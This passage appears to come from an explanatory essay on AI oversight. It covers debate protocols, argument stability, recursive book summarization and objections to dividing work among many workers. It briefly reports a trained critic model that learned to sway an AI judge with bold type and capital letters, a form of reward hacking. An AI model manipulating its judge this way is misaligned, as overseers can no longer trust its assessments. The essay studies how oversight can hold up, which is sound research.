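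In the protocol that Li and colleagues propose, the opponent can either win by showing that an argument is too sensitive or choose a subclaim to debate next. ρ is 4 in the first example and 50 in the second. A tree that splits each claim into 99 subclaims over three levels has almost a million leaves. But if ρ is 4 at every step and the main claim is false, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false leaf, and the chance that none of 300 debates reaches one is under 1%. This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier protocol's held only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

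Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that it is unknown how many real questions have stable arguments. They show that a claim with enough independent evidence has a stable argument, but then somebody must establish that the evidence is independent. Commenting on their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020. The protocol excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

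The first attempt to train models this way failed before it could test the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and questions about long passages. The smallest model's accuracy as an estimator stayed around 60%, and the provers' subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, and their debates were too shallow for obfuscation to matter much.

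A simpler kind of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe training in which one model solves a competition mathematics problem, another criticizes the solution, and an AI judge decides. Training with an AI judge instead of the true answers lowered accuracy, and adding the critic recovered about 45% of that loss. The critic also learned to sway the judge with bold type and capital letters, and accuracy collapsed in early runs that didn't limit the length of its criticism.

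### Fragile claims in a book summary

None of these papers applies stability to summaries, but the idea is useful for them. Suppose the claim "she slowly comes to resent him" is based on 20 passages, and a reader would accept it if at least ten of them really showed resentment. If the claim is false, the model has misread at least 11 of the 20. An overseer who checks four of them at random will find a misreading about 97% of the time.

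Other claims depend on a single leaf. "Dr. Marsh's alibi is false" depends on the repairman's remark about the clock, and "Elizabeth accepts a proposal at the ball" depends on what "hand" means in one sentence. One mistake is enough to make either claim false, so the overseer has to check the passage and enough of the text around it. An overseer with limited time could ask how many leaf errors would make each claim in a summary false, and read most closely for the claims that a single error would make false.

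The debate protocols go further and reject fragile arguments. This makes sense for scientific conclusions, since one that depends on a single paper deserves suspicion, but it would be a bad rule for summarizing a mystery, where the murderer's identity may depend on a single clue, such as a clock.

The claim that a summary leaves out nothing important is especially fragile, because one overlooked remark can make it false. In a book of 200 chunks, it holds only if none of the 200 contains anything important that the summary omits. That gives a ρ of at least 200, even without counting themes that no single chunk reveals. An overseer checking chunks to confirm this claim therefore can't rely on a small sample, though they can for the claim about resentment.

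### Can the work be divided at all?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more basic objection, arguing that many hard problems can't be divided among workers who each know only a little about the whole, and that this is visible every day in ordinary companies. He said this was a one-sided intuition and that his considered view was less negative. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. An owner who is also an expert in contract law will usually get a better contract than the two of them together, although people have had centuries and plenty of financial reasons to close the gap.

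Wentworth also pointed to an experiment by Ought in which people worked on programming puzzles in relay, each spending a few minutes and then leaving notes in a shared document for the next person. According to a participant, people spent their turns catching up and repeating work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in five minutes. A commenter with experience of engineering teams described the same difficulty. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the software, and only someone who understands both will think of it. In the commenter's view, ten people can design a product if they constantly explain things to one another, but replacing them with 100 people who each have a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

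Very large trees may also favor persuasive messages over true ones. If a worker near the bottom returns a striking claim, the workers above may pass it on because it is striking. Similarly, distorted claims that look important are likely to survive in a summarization tree.

Wentworth accepts that assembly lines divide work well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about real-world problems. But if a method oversees everything by dividing it, a single important subproblem that can't be divided could spoil the result.

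Wei Dai replied that, in economic theory, most of the inefficiency of organizations comes from people having different interests. Copies of one AI model might not have this problem. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing. Even people who trust each other find it hard to know how much of a burden a request will be for someone else.

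Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave probably the strongest reply. He argued that if one model fills every position in the tree, its developers can work out one elaborate procedure for dividing tasks and use it everywhere, while a company has to teach its procedures to every employee. Wentworth accepted this point. He said that proposals that depend on it should make it central, and that researchers should test it on people now. Shah had also predicted that the relay would go badly, because ten minutes is too short to explain a hard problem to the next person. He would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

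These replies weaken the comparison with companies more than they answer the point about context. A thousand copies of a model can share the same goals and follow an excellent procedure, but the copy whose text mentions the slow clock may still have no information about the alibi.

### Dividing only the judging

Wentworth's examples are about dividing the work, while oversight only requires people to divide the judging. OpenAI's summarization tree divided both, but these are separate choices.

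| | Each judge sees a part | A judge sees the whole |
|---|---|---|
| **Many workers, each with a part** | Labelers judge single nodes of a summarization tree | Readers of the book rate the tree's final summary |
| **One worker with everything** | A model summarizes a novel in one pass, and judges check its claims one by one | A reader of the novel reviews that summary |

With current models, an overseer can choose the bottom left arrangement, in which the model that writes the summary has read about both the alibi and the clock. Wentworth's objection to dividing the work then no longer applies to the writing, but it still applies to some of the judging. A reviewer who sees only the specification for a laser can confirm that the laser meets it, but can't tell that different software would have made the laser unnecessary.

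*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a debate in which only the human is limited to a small part of the work. One AI system writes out every step, a second reads all of them and points to one it considers wrong, and a person checks that step. The person makes a single check however long the work is. But a person must be able to judge every step, and work written out this way may be far too long for even an AI system to produce. If the systems shorten it by expanding only the disputed parts, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

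The post uses legislation as its example of work that needs such an opponent. Robert Moses, an unelected official in New York, wrote laws that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who voted for them didn't realize what a few key phrases would do. The post suggests that if an AI system drafts laws, an equally skilled system should argue against the draft.

A critic that has read the whole text can also point out what a summary is missing. If the summary leaves out the heroine's resentment, the critic can cite ten passages that show it. At the pace of OpenAI's labelers, a judge can read those in 25 minutes and then decide whether the theme belongs in the summary. The critic's objection is stable, since it still holds if the judge rejects one or two of the passages. But if the critic raises no objection, the judge learns only that the critic didn't find an omission or didn't report one.
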